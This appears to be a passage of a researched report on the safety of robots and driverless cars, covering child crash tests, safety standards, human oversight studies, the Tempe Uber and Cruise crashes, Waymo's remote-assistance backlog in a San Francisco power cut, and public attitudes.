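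The fenced arm is the safest of the four for a child, although its designers never had to consider children. Its weak point is a gap in the fence or an open gate, where the safety distances are based on data about workers' bodies and movements.

Engineers use the formula *S* = *KT* + *C* to calculate the distance *S* that a light curtain must stand from the danger. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the time the machine takes to stop and *C* allows for a hand that reaches through before the curtain detects it. The standard value of *K* for a walking person is 1.6 metres a second. For an arm that stops in 0.3 seconds, the curtain must stand about half a metre away, plus *C*.

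Ding and colleagues' humanoid takes up to about 1.1 seconds to stop after detecting a person, so it needs about 1.8 metres, plus *C*. Its cell is only 1.5 metres wide, and the robot may also be walking towards the person. A child running at 3 metres a second would cover 3.3 metres before the robot stopped. A footnote in the draft of ISO 13482 warns that the figures in this distance standard may not suit elderly people and children, but the warning does not give engineers better figures.

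The delivery robot is the only one of the four with published crash tests using a child dummy. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a 60-kilogram mobility robot, about as heavy as some delivery and cleaning robots, into a dummy representing a child aged three to five. They also tested the robot carrying a passenger dummy, for a total weight of 133 kilograms. Earlier robot crash tests had mostly used industrial arms and focused on upper-body injuries to adult workers.

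The researchers found no significant risk of serious injury from the blow to the child's head or chest when the robot was moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. At 3.1 metres a second, the unladen robot had a 32% chance of seriously injuring the child's chest, and the heavier one had a 51% chance. For an adult hit at that speed, the more likely injury was a broken shin, at 33%.

The higher speed is the speed at which the robot and the child meet. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second hits a child running towards it at 1.6 with a combined speed of 3.1 metres a second. A tester who drove the same robot into a stationary dummy would record a low risk and could approve a speed limit that endangers a running child.

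A child hit by a slow robot could still be seriously hurt by the fall. In seven of 14 trials with a child dummy, the dummy's head hit the ground hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not, and this could happen after slow collisions as well as fast ones. A real child might stay upright or put out a hand, which a dummy can't do, so the trials show how bad a fall can be rather than how often a collision will cause one. The researchers' simulations also suggest that rubber covers on the robots would greatly reduce injury from the first blow, but the covers would not cushion the child's head against the ground.

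### What sector rules get right

These differences are a good argument for separate tests. A requirement that every robot be "safe around children" would give an engineer almost no guidance. People working on particular machines found specific values for fence distance, contact force, stopping time and bumper stiffness by investigating how those machines hurt people. An aviation inspector could contribute little to a table of forces on a worker's forearm.

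Sector rules also work well when the operator can enforce their conditions. A factory that keeps visitors out can reasonably use data on adult workers, and requiring tests with child dummies there would add costs without protecting anyone. ISO 10218 sensibly lists exclusions so that buyers can see which uses the evidence doesn't cover. Problems arise when an owner puts the machine to one of those uses.

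ISO's system already allows for some common rules. General standards cover matters such as emergency stops and risk assessment, and a standard for one type of machine can depart from them when there is a reason to. The draft ISO 13482 also applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one falls within the standard's scope, so a maker can't avoid it just by selling a household robot for warehouse work as well.

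### Where the rules meet

Recognizing the hazards in the Xinjiang and Tolleson cases required knowledge from more than one field. Factory engineers know how far a moving robot can reach, and fairground operators know that children push to the front, but the boy's safety depended on someone combining the two. In Tolleson, one company was flying aircraft while another was putting up a crane, and each could have followed its own industry's safety routine without telling the other anything.

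Robots in the same hospital can also fall under different rules. A surgical robot is a medical device, but a robot that carries linen through the corridor probably isn't, even though it passes patients on crutches. Depending on its design, it may come under the rules for service robots or those for driverless industrial trucks. Tests of those trucks use cylinders to stand in for people, and the cylinders don't move much like someone on crutches.

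After comparing road, rail, sea and air transport, the National Engineering Policy Centre chose to study healthcare as a contrasting sector. Medicine has long dealt with people who are frail, very young or unable to get out of the way, whom factory rules mostly did not have to cover. Makers of medical devices in Britain, the EU and the United States must report serious injuries to a regulator, which can then warn other hospitals that use the same device.

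Under a duty like that, a warning about the injury in Shanxi might have reached Xinjiang before the second injury three months later. But the two cases are weak evidence that divisions between sectors cause the problem. In both, the same model reportedly hurt a child at the same kind of event in the same country, so one regulator for public shows with a working reporting system could have been enough. China's draft plan would standardise unique identifiers for humanoids, which could help investigators connect such cases if someone also collects the reports.

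The stronger evidence against purely separate rules is that safety knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. Industrial engineers had a formula for how far to keep people from a machine that takes time to stop, but the show's organisers apparently let a child stand within range of a robot's spinning kick. A shared rule could have required anyone running a robot near the public to work out how far it can reach and how soon it can stop, without having to cover choreography.

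ISO has begun to draft a standard of this kind. The working draft, ISO 25874, would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, and ISO notes in its summary that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. The draft excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it would mainly help with machines that fit neither. It also excludes medical, military and flying robots, commercial floor cleaners and anything that carries people. The same child may run out to meet a drone or a pavement robot delivering to the house, but the two machines would still fall under different rules.

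## What experiments and operations show about human oversight

Makers often rely on a person to prevent harm when a machine encounters a situation its tests didn't cover. That person may be an approver, who must agree before the machine acts, such as a drone operator who confirms a target before the aircraft fires. A supervisor watches the machine and steps in if something goes wrong, as a safety driver does in a test car. A remote adviser responds only when the machine requests help, as do the agents who assist Waymo's robotaxis. All three need enough information, time and power to change what happens, and experiments and accidents show that they often lack at least one of these.

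### When control counts as meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should stay in control of lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arguing that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but may have neither the information nor the options to influence it.

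They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

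Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, neither group meets this requirement.

People can control a machine without being near it when it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that if a car handles cyclists badly, a city could keep it under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane. By the same reasoning, a fence around a factory robot is a form of human control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence that real drivers are able and motivated to do any task a design gives them.

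Their account is more useful for assigning responsibility than for judging safety. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and whose reasons should count.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

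These duties don't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, but the EU has to take it into account when it writes new rules for them.

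### What experiments found about attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why automation is hard to supervise. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation fails. Operators get less practice at running the process by hand, yet they have to take over when conditions are abnormal and skill matters most. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, but experiments support much of its argument.

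In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times every half-hour, it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report each of these jumps. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance declined only slightly after that.

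Boredom is only part of the explanation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. They monitored the engines very well when that was their only task. People seem to move their attention to the tasks that need it, which is sensible until the automation fails. A car that drives consistently well is therefore likely to get less attention from its supervisor, which is a problem for developers.

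Failures in these experiments came every few minutes, but a safety driver may go days without a dangerous one. Supervision on real roads could therefore be worse than in the experiments, although a driver in traffic has much stronger reasons to pay attention.

Approvers can also rely too much on the system they are checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a computer aid for a simulated flight task. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events that required action. Those with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed, even though their instruments showed these events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

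*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and found over-reliance among experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. If so, making overseers aware of the tendency, as Article 14 requires, won't be enough, and a second person's approval may add less protection than it seems to.

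Even a driver who notices a problem needs time to take over. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers take longer when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 when they had been reading, and the slowest response took about 26 seconds.

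A car moving at 11 metres a second, about 25 mph, travels about 28 metres during a 2.5-second delay. If it then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in less than 8 more metres, so the delay accounts for most of the stopping distance. Drivers in most of these experiments also heard or saw a request to take over, whereas a safety driver often has to notice without a prompt that the software is making a mistake.

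### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crossing. One employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official investigation report.

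| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
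| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The software detected her early enough, but it discarded her earlier positions every time it changed her classification, so it couldn't track her steady movement across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. The company clearly knew that people do this, but left the supervisor in the car to deal with it. Its training for supervisors included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and supervisors told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way.

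The one-second hold was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and it gave the supervisor time to take over. But the software didn't alert her when the hold began. When the hold ended, the software would use the maximum braking Uber allowed, but only if that could still prevent a collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Braking during that second would probably not have saved her under Uber's braking limits, which also restricted how quickly the force could build up. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph. But she was about 107 metres away when the software first detected her. At the speed the car was then travelling, an attentive driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have needed about 75 metres to stop. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably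 have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

The supervisor's phone was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

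Each of the other defences had a gap that Uber expected something else to cover:

- Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
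- Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. It removed one after a new tablet made it easier to record events, which also allowed the company to run more cars.
- Uber banned phone use and had a camera facing the supervisor, but it rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 supervisors breaking the rule. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's videos before the crash.

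The defences also depended on one another. The supervisor had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and the software's usual success probably made her more willing to look away. With Volvo's system off and the second person gone, she was the only backup, and a sudden software failure had about a one in three chance of happening while she was looking down.

The NTSB identified the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and its failure to address over-reliance on the software. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

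Before this crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in 18 months of automated driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. The test cars therefore rarely hit anyone during supervised testing, though we can't tell from these records how often a supervisor prevented it. Uber resumed tests nine months later with two people in each car, real-time monitoring of their attention and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also removed the one-second hold and changed the software so that it stored each object's past locations. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

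### How many remote advisers a fleet needs

A remote adviser doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, and the car can usually wait for an answer. The difficulty is having enough advisers when many cars need help at once.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 cars, and each sends a question every two hours. If each question takes an agent a minute to answer, agents have 1,500 minutes of work every hour, which keeps 25 of them busy on average. If the questions are unrelated, the number of busy agents varies by about five either way, so a centre with 40 agents would almost never keep a car waiting.

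Now suppose something prompts every car to send a question within the same ten minutes. Answering the questions as they arrive would take 300 agents. The 40 on duty would need 75 minutes to clear the queue, and the average car would wait about half an hour. A car stuck at a junction may also block others, which then send questions of their own.

To find this problem in advance, the company would have to test the support centre itself, for example by sending it a simulated surge.

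### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

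Waymo at first refused to tell California's Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it gave the commission some figures in a filing (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that fit the commission's definition of a stop in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that it couldn't always tell whether a car had needed help.

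According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. If each of the 829 cars had sent a one-minute question within the same ten minutes, they would have kept 83 agents busy, on top of those helping cars in other cities.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At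 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit (2026).

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service didn't clear the cars that were already stuck. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. An agent who helps one car at a time may not be able to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

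Waymo and the city disagree on some details. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city counted at least four incidents. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. The city also accepts that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

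Both management and design contributed to this. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Managers could have paused the service sooner. The cars followed their design, but engineers had chosen to let a car wait at a junction until it got an answer.

Waymo had some warning that its support could fail under pressure. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts, which may have made them look more dependable than they were.

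Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights surge, and it can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. This solves the capacity problem partly by reducing human oversight, which is probably the right choice for a manoeuvre the cars had already completed thousands of times. But some requests may have prevented mistakes, and Waymo doesn't report in either of its accounts how often agents told a car not to go.

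San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to join exercises with city agencies when asked. Such an exercise could have exposed the shortage of agents and the unanswered hotline without a real emergency.

### The Senate inquiry into remote operators

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that none of the seven would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car, according to SFCTA.

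Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate how large a surge a company could handle. The senator's office also treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than companies suggest. This is partly fair, but a car set to be cautious may request help in situations it would have handled correctly, so fewer requests aren't necessarily better.

According to the report, about half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo put the average one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for those overseas. Across the companies that answered, average delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds.

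These delays matter most if a person steers the car remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 mph. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An extra tenth of a second makes almost no difference to a car that has stopped to wait for advice. In San Francisco the waits lasted minutes because too few agents were available.

Location doesn't explain the best-known wrong answer either. The NTSB reported that the agent who told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan. All the companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software did not do so in Austin. That safeguard is weak. The car requested help because its software was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. As in Tempe, the software and the person were each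 supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

### Where human help works

The cases above are failures, and investigators and senators have little reason to write about the questions that agents answer correctly. Waymo says its agents usually respond promptly, and its cars were completing tens of thousands of trips a day in California at the time of the power cut. Its low injury rate reflects the performance of the cars and their remote staff together, so the rate would be higher if bad advice were causing many injuries.

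Remote help is most likely to work when the car can wait somewhere safe and the question has a clear answer that the agent can see. For instance, an agent looking at a traffic cone on a verge can probably tell whether workers have closed the lane or just left the cone behind. A 20-second delay is harmless in that case, but it would be far too long if a child ran into the road, so the software has to handle that situation alone.

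Companies could also have a second agent check the riskiest answers, such as those about school buses. The two agents would sometimes make the same mistake, since both would see the same unclear picture. Double-checking every question would double the number of agents needed, so a second check makes sense only for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

People are also useful after an incident, when the next decision can take minutes or days. After a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, a remote agent called emergency services. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash. These decisions come closer to the meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because the people making them can understand the system and expect to answer for it.

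In San Francisco, the decision to suspend service came almost an hour after the surge began. A company could shorten that delay by deciding in advance to stop sending out cars once the queue for agents reaches a set length.

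## How failures affect public acceptability

A robotaxi company needs passengers who will ride in its cars, other people who will share the street with those cars, and a government that will let them operate. Surveys often combine these kinds of support as "trust" or "acceptance", but a failure can damage one more than the others. Someone who distrusts robotaxis can choose not to order one but can't avoid them so easily as a pedestrian, and pedestrians usually gain nothing from the trip.

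YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 American adults in May 2026, asked about all three:

| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you "personally want to ride in a driverless car"? | 36%, including 4% who already had | 55% | 10% |
| How safe would you feel as "a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars"? | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| Do you "support or oppose allowing driverless taxis to operate" in your city or town? | 31% | 51% | 18% |

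More people would feel unsafe as pedestrians than oppose driverless taxis, so at least 11% of those polled would feel unsafe but don't oppose them. Some of this fear is about traffic in general, since 26% would feel unsafe walking in a city without driverless cars.

Support can also depend on conditions. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Toronto residents would let Waymo test its cars there, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. In the YouGov poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Some people who answered "oppose" may therefore object more to the current terms than to the cars.

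Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all". The 23% who would be at least somewhat comfortable were fewer than the 36% in YouGov's poll who wanted to ride or already had, perhaps because some people may want to try a ride that they expect to find uncomfortable. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in early 2025, 13% of US drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Owning a driverless car is a bigger commitment than riding in one, and Miami Herald's *Gallup* reported in April 2026 that about 19% of Americans would own or lease one.

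YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners also feel uncomfortable with driverless cars, though they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

### Does using robotaxis build trust?

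Only 5% of the Americans in Pew's survey had ridden in a driverless car. Of these riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that riding changed anyone's mind. Pew would have found the same figures without any change in opinion if 30% of the people who were already comfortable had taken a ride, along with 3% of everyone else. That is quite plausible, because people who dislike the idea of a driverless car rarely order a ride in one.

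Comparisons between places have a similar problem. In YouGov's May poll, 22% of people in the western United States were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. Many of the earliest robotaxi services were in western cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco. In Texas, FOX 4's *Poll* reported that 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin had the highest share despite the school-bus violations there, but it also had Waymo's service before the other two cities did.

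But companies choose where to launch, and they probably prefer cities with permissive laws, mild weather and many people who like new technology. In the YouGov poll, worry also varied with income, with 19% of people in households earning at least $100,000 very worried, compared with 38% in households earning less than $50,000. People in a richer city would therefore probably seem more trusting even if it had no robotaxis.

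Most residents can remain wary of autonomous ride-hailing even when it operates locally. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that, in a spring 2026 survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, most doubted that such services were safe and only 5% had recently used one.

National trends in public acceptance are mixed. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis over those years, even as real services spread. But the share of drivers who told AAA they would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% in the year to early 2025. The share of Americans who would feel safe as pedestrians among driverless cars also rose, from 23% in YouGov's earlier poll *Driverless Cars* to 27% in May 2026, though a change that small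 could be chance. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) also suggests that the public may be becoming more accepting of the cars.

Researchers could test whether exposure builds trust by surveying the same people before and after a service opens, or by giving free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers.

### How much safety people demand

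In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half the participants answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for a ride-hailing company. In a sample of 1,745 people, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way that participant did. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from the car.

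In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average required a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is a medium-sized effect in psychology. Most of the demand for safety therefore applied to human drivers too. Someone who held human drivers to the 68% standard would turn down about two thirds of them, and hardly anyone does that when ordering a ride, so people probably accept much less safety in practice than they ask for in a survey.

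The researchers also tested whether people demand so much of self-driving cars because they have a high opinion of their own driving. They told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for the others, and demanded less of human drivers. But they demanded about as much of self-driving cars as before.

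Liu, Wang and Vincent found in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* that people in China and South Korea wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. According to Waymo's own figures, its cars already meet that demand, with less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

Yet when YouGov asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% of Americans chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. Many people may therefore resist driverless cars because they don't know or don't believe the safety evidence, rather than because they demand too much. The question covered all driverless cars, including those of companies that publish no mileage, so "not sure" would have been a reasonable answer, but only 15% gave it.

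### Who gets the blame for the same crash

Other researchers describe the same crash to two groups, telling one group that a person was driving and the other that an automated system was. They often report the result as *d*, the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used a range of driving mistakes. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) used six incidents, each with several possible outcomes. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a vehicle that swerves to avoid another, loses control and kills a pedestrian.

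| Experiment | Participants | Who received more blame | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues, two studies | 198 and 317 | The machine | 0.3 in each |
| Zhang and colleagues, five incidents | 206 in Britain | The machine | 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, bus incident | The same 206 | The human driver | 0.4 |
| Chu and colleagues | 259 in China | The machine | 0.6 |

A *d* of 0.6 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who read about the machine would assign more blame about two times in three. The tendency is clear, but many people don't share it. The values for the first two papers are rough conversions from their published statistics.

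In the bus incident, passengers got off a bus and stepped into the road from in front of it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to anticipate this, but expect a machine to do better when something happens without warning. They tested this on another 200 people by changing how much warning the driver had. For example, the driver had more reason to expect pedestrians to emerge from in front of a stopped bus than from in front of a lorry. Participants tended to blame the human driver more when the warning signs were clear, and the machine more when they were weak. The effect was small and only just statistically significant.

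People could judge the Santa Monica crash in opposite ways. Someone who pictures a child darting out between cars might expect a machine to react in time, while someone who pictures a school at drop-off time might expect that a human driver would already have slowed down.

In the first of these experiments, participants blamed the machine more than the human when the incident caused damage or injury, but not when it was a near miss. This may help explain why Waymo's school-bus violations hurt its business less than an injury might have.

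Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias against self-driving vehicles. Rachlinski and Wistrich found it among 967 trial judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found a similar bias in moral dilemmas, where participants generally judged the same action more permissible when a human driver took it.

### When a person shares control

The pattern changes when a human and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about a car with a main driver and a backup, each either a human or a machine. In some stories, the backup overrode the main driver's correct choice and killed a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake, whether human or machine.

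In other stories, the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it. Participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale, in samples of 786 and 382 people. A machine that was driving received 68 points of blame when its backup was another machine, but 57 for the same mistake when its backup was a human.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 people, the human received only 2.6 points more than the machine.

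In the Tempe crash, Uber's software and its human supervisor also both failed. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had legal reasons for treating the two differently, so the case doesn't prove that the same bias affected the outcome. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will react too mildly to faulty software when there is a person to blame, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Toronto residents want a human behind the wheel, which could make the public more willing to allow a service but also draw attention away from faults in its software.

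### Why people judge machines more harshly

The public probably reacts more strongly to self-driving car crashes partly because the technology is unfamiliar. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much attention as that of the woman killed by Uber's test car. They cite AAA polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a month after that crash. By early 2025 the share had fallen back to about 60%, so the effect of even a well-known death may fade.

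Lack of control is another possible explanation. A University of Texas survey found that three in four Americans want to be able to take over manually if something goes wrong. But passengers can't control an ordinary taxi either, and Shariff's participants still demanded more of the machine than of a human driver. Drivers in the AAA Foundation's surveys also became more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis. A train runs on a track, usually away from pedestrians and traffic, so people may care less about having control than about how much can go wrong.

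People's belief in their own driving skill seems to explain less of their distrust of driverless cars than researchers first expected. In the YouGov poll, 72% of Americans thought that a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, and 65% thought the same of a car driven by an average person. Most of the distrust therefore remains when people aren't judging their own driving. The attempt to lower people's demands by correcting their view of their own skill failed, which also suggests that this belief matters less than expected.

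Machines also make errors that a person wouldn't. Paul Newman, an engineer who developed driverless vehicles, told the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2020 that the vehicles would make far fewer mistakes than people, but that their mistakes would probably be "different in nature". Franklin and colleagues tested a similar idea using situations that people find easy but machines may not, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants rated the situations as harder for a machine but still blamed it more than a human, so they apparently did not accept the difficulty as an excuse. Strange errors are also worrying because if a car fails at something any driver could do, people can't easily guess what else it will get wrong.

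### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped.

Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and began to pull the car over, which is often the right response to a minor collision. But the woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries, and the other driver fled.

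Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the collision and would not have driven on without checking. A human driver might also have hit the pedestrian, but dragging the pedestrian afterwards was the kind of error that people find hard to excuse.

Cruise met several public agencies the next day. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, about 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody described it to the officials. Staff planned to play the video without explaining it, and a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Its statements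 to the press described the hard braking but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

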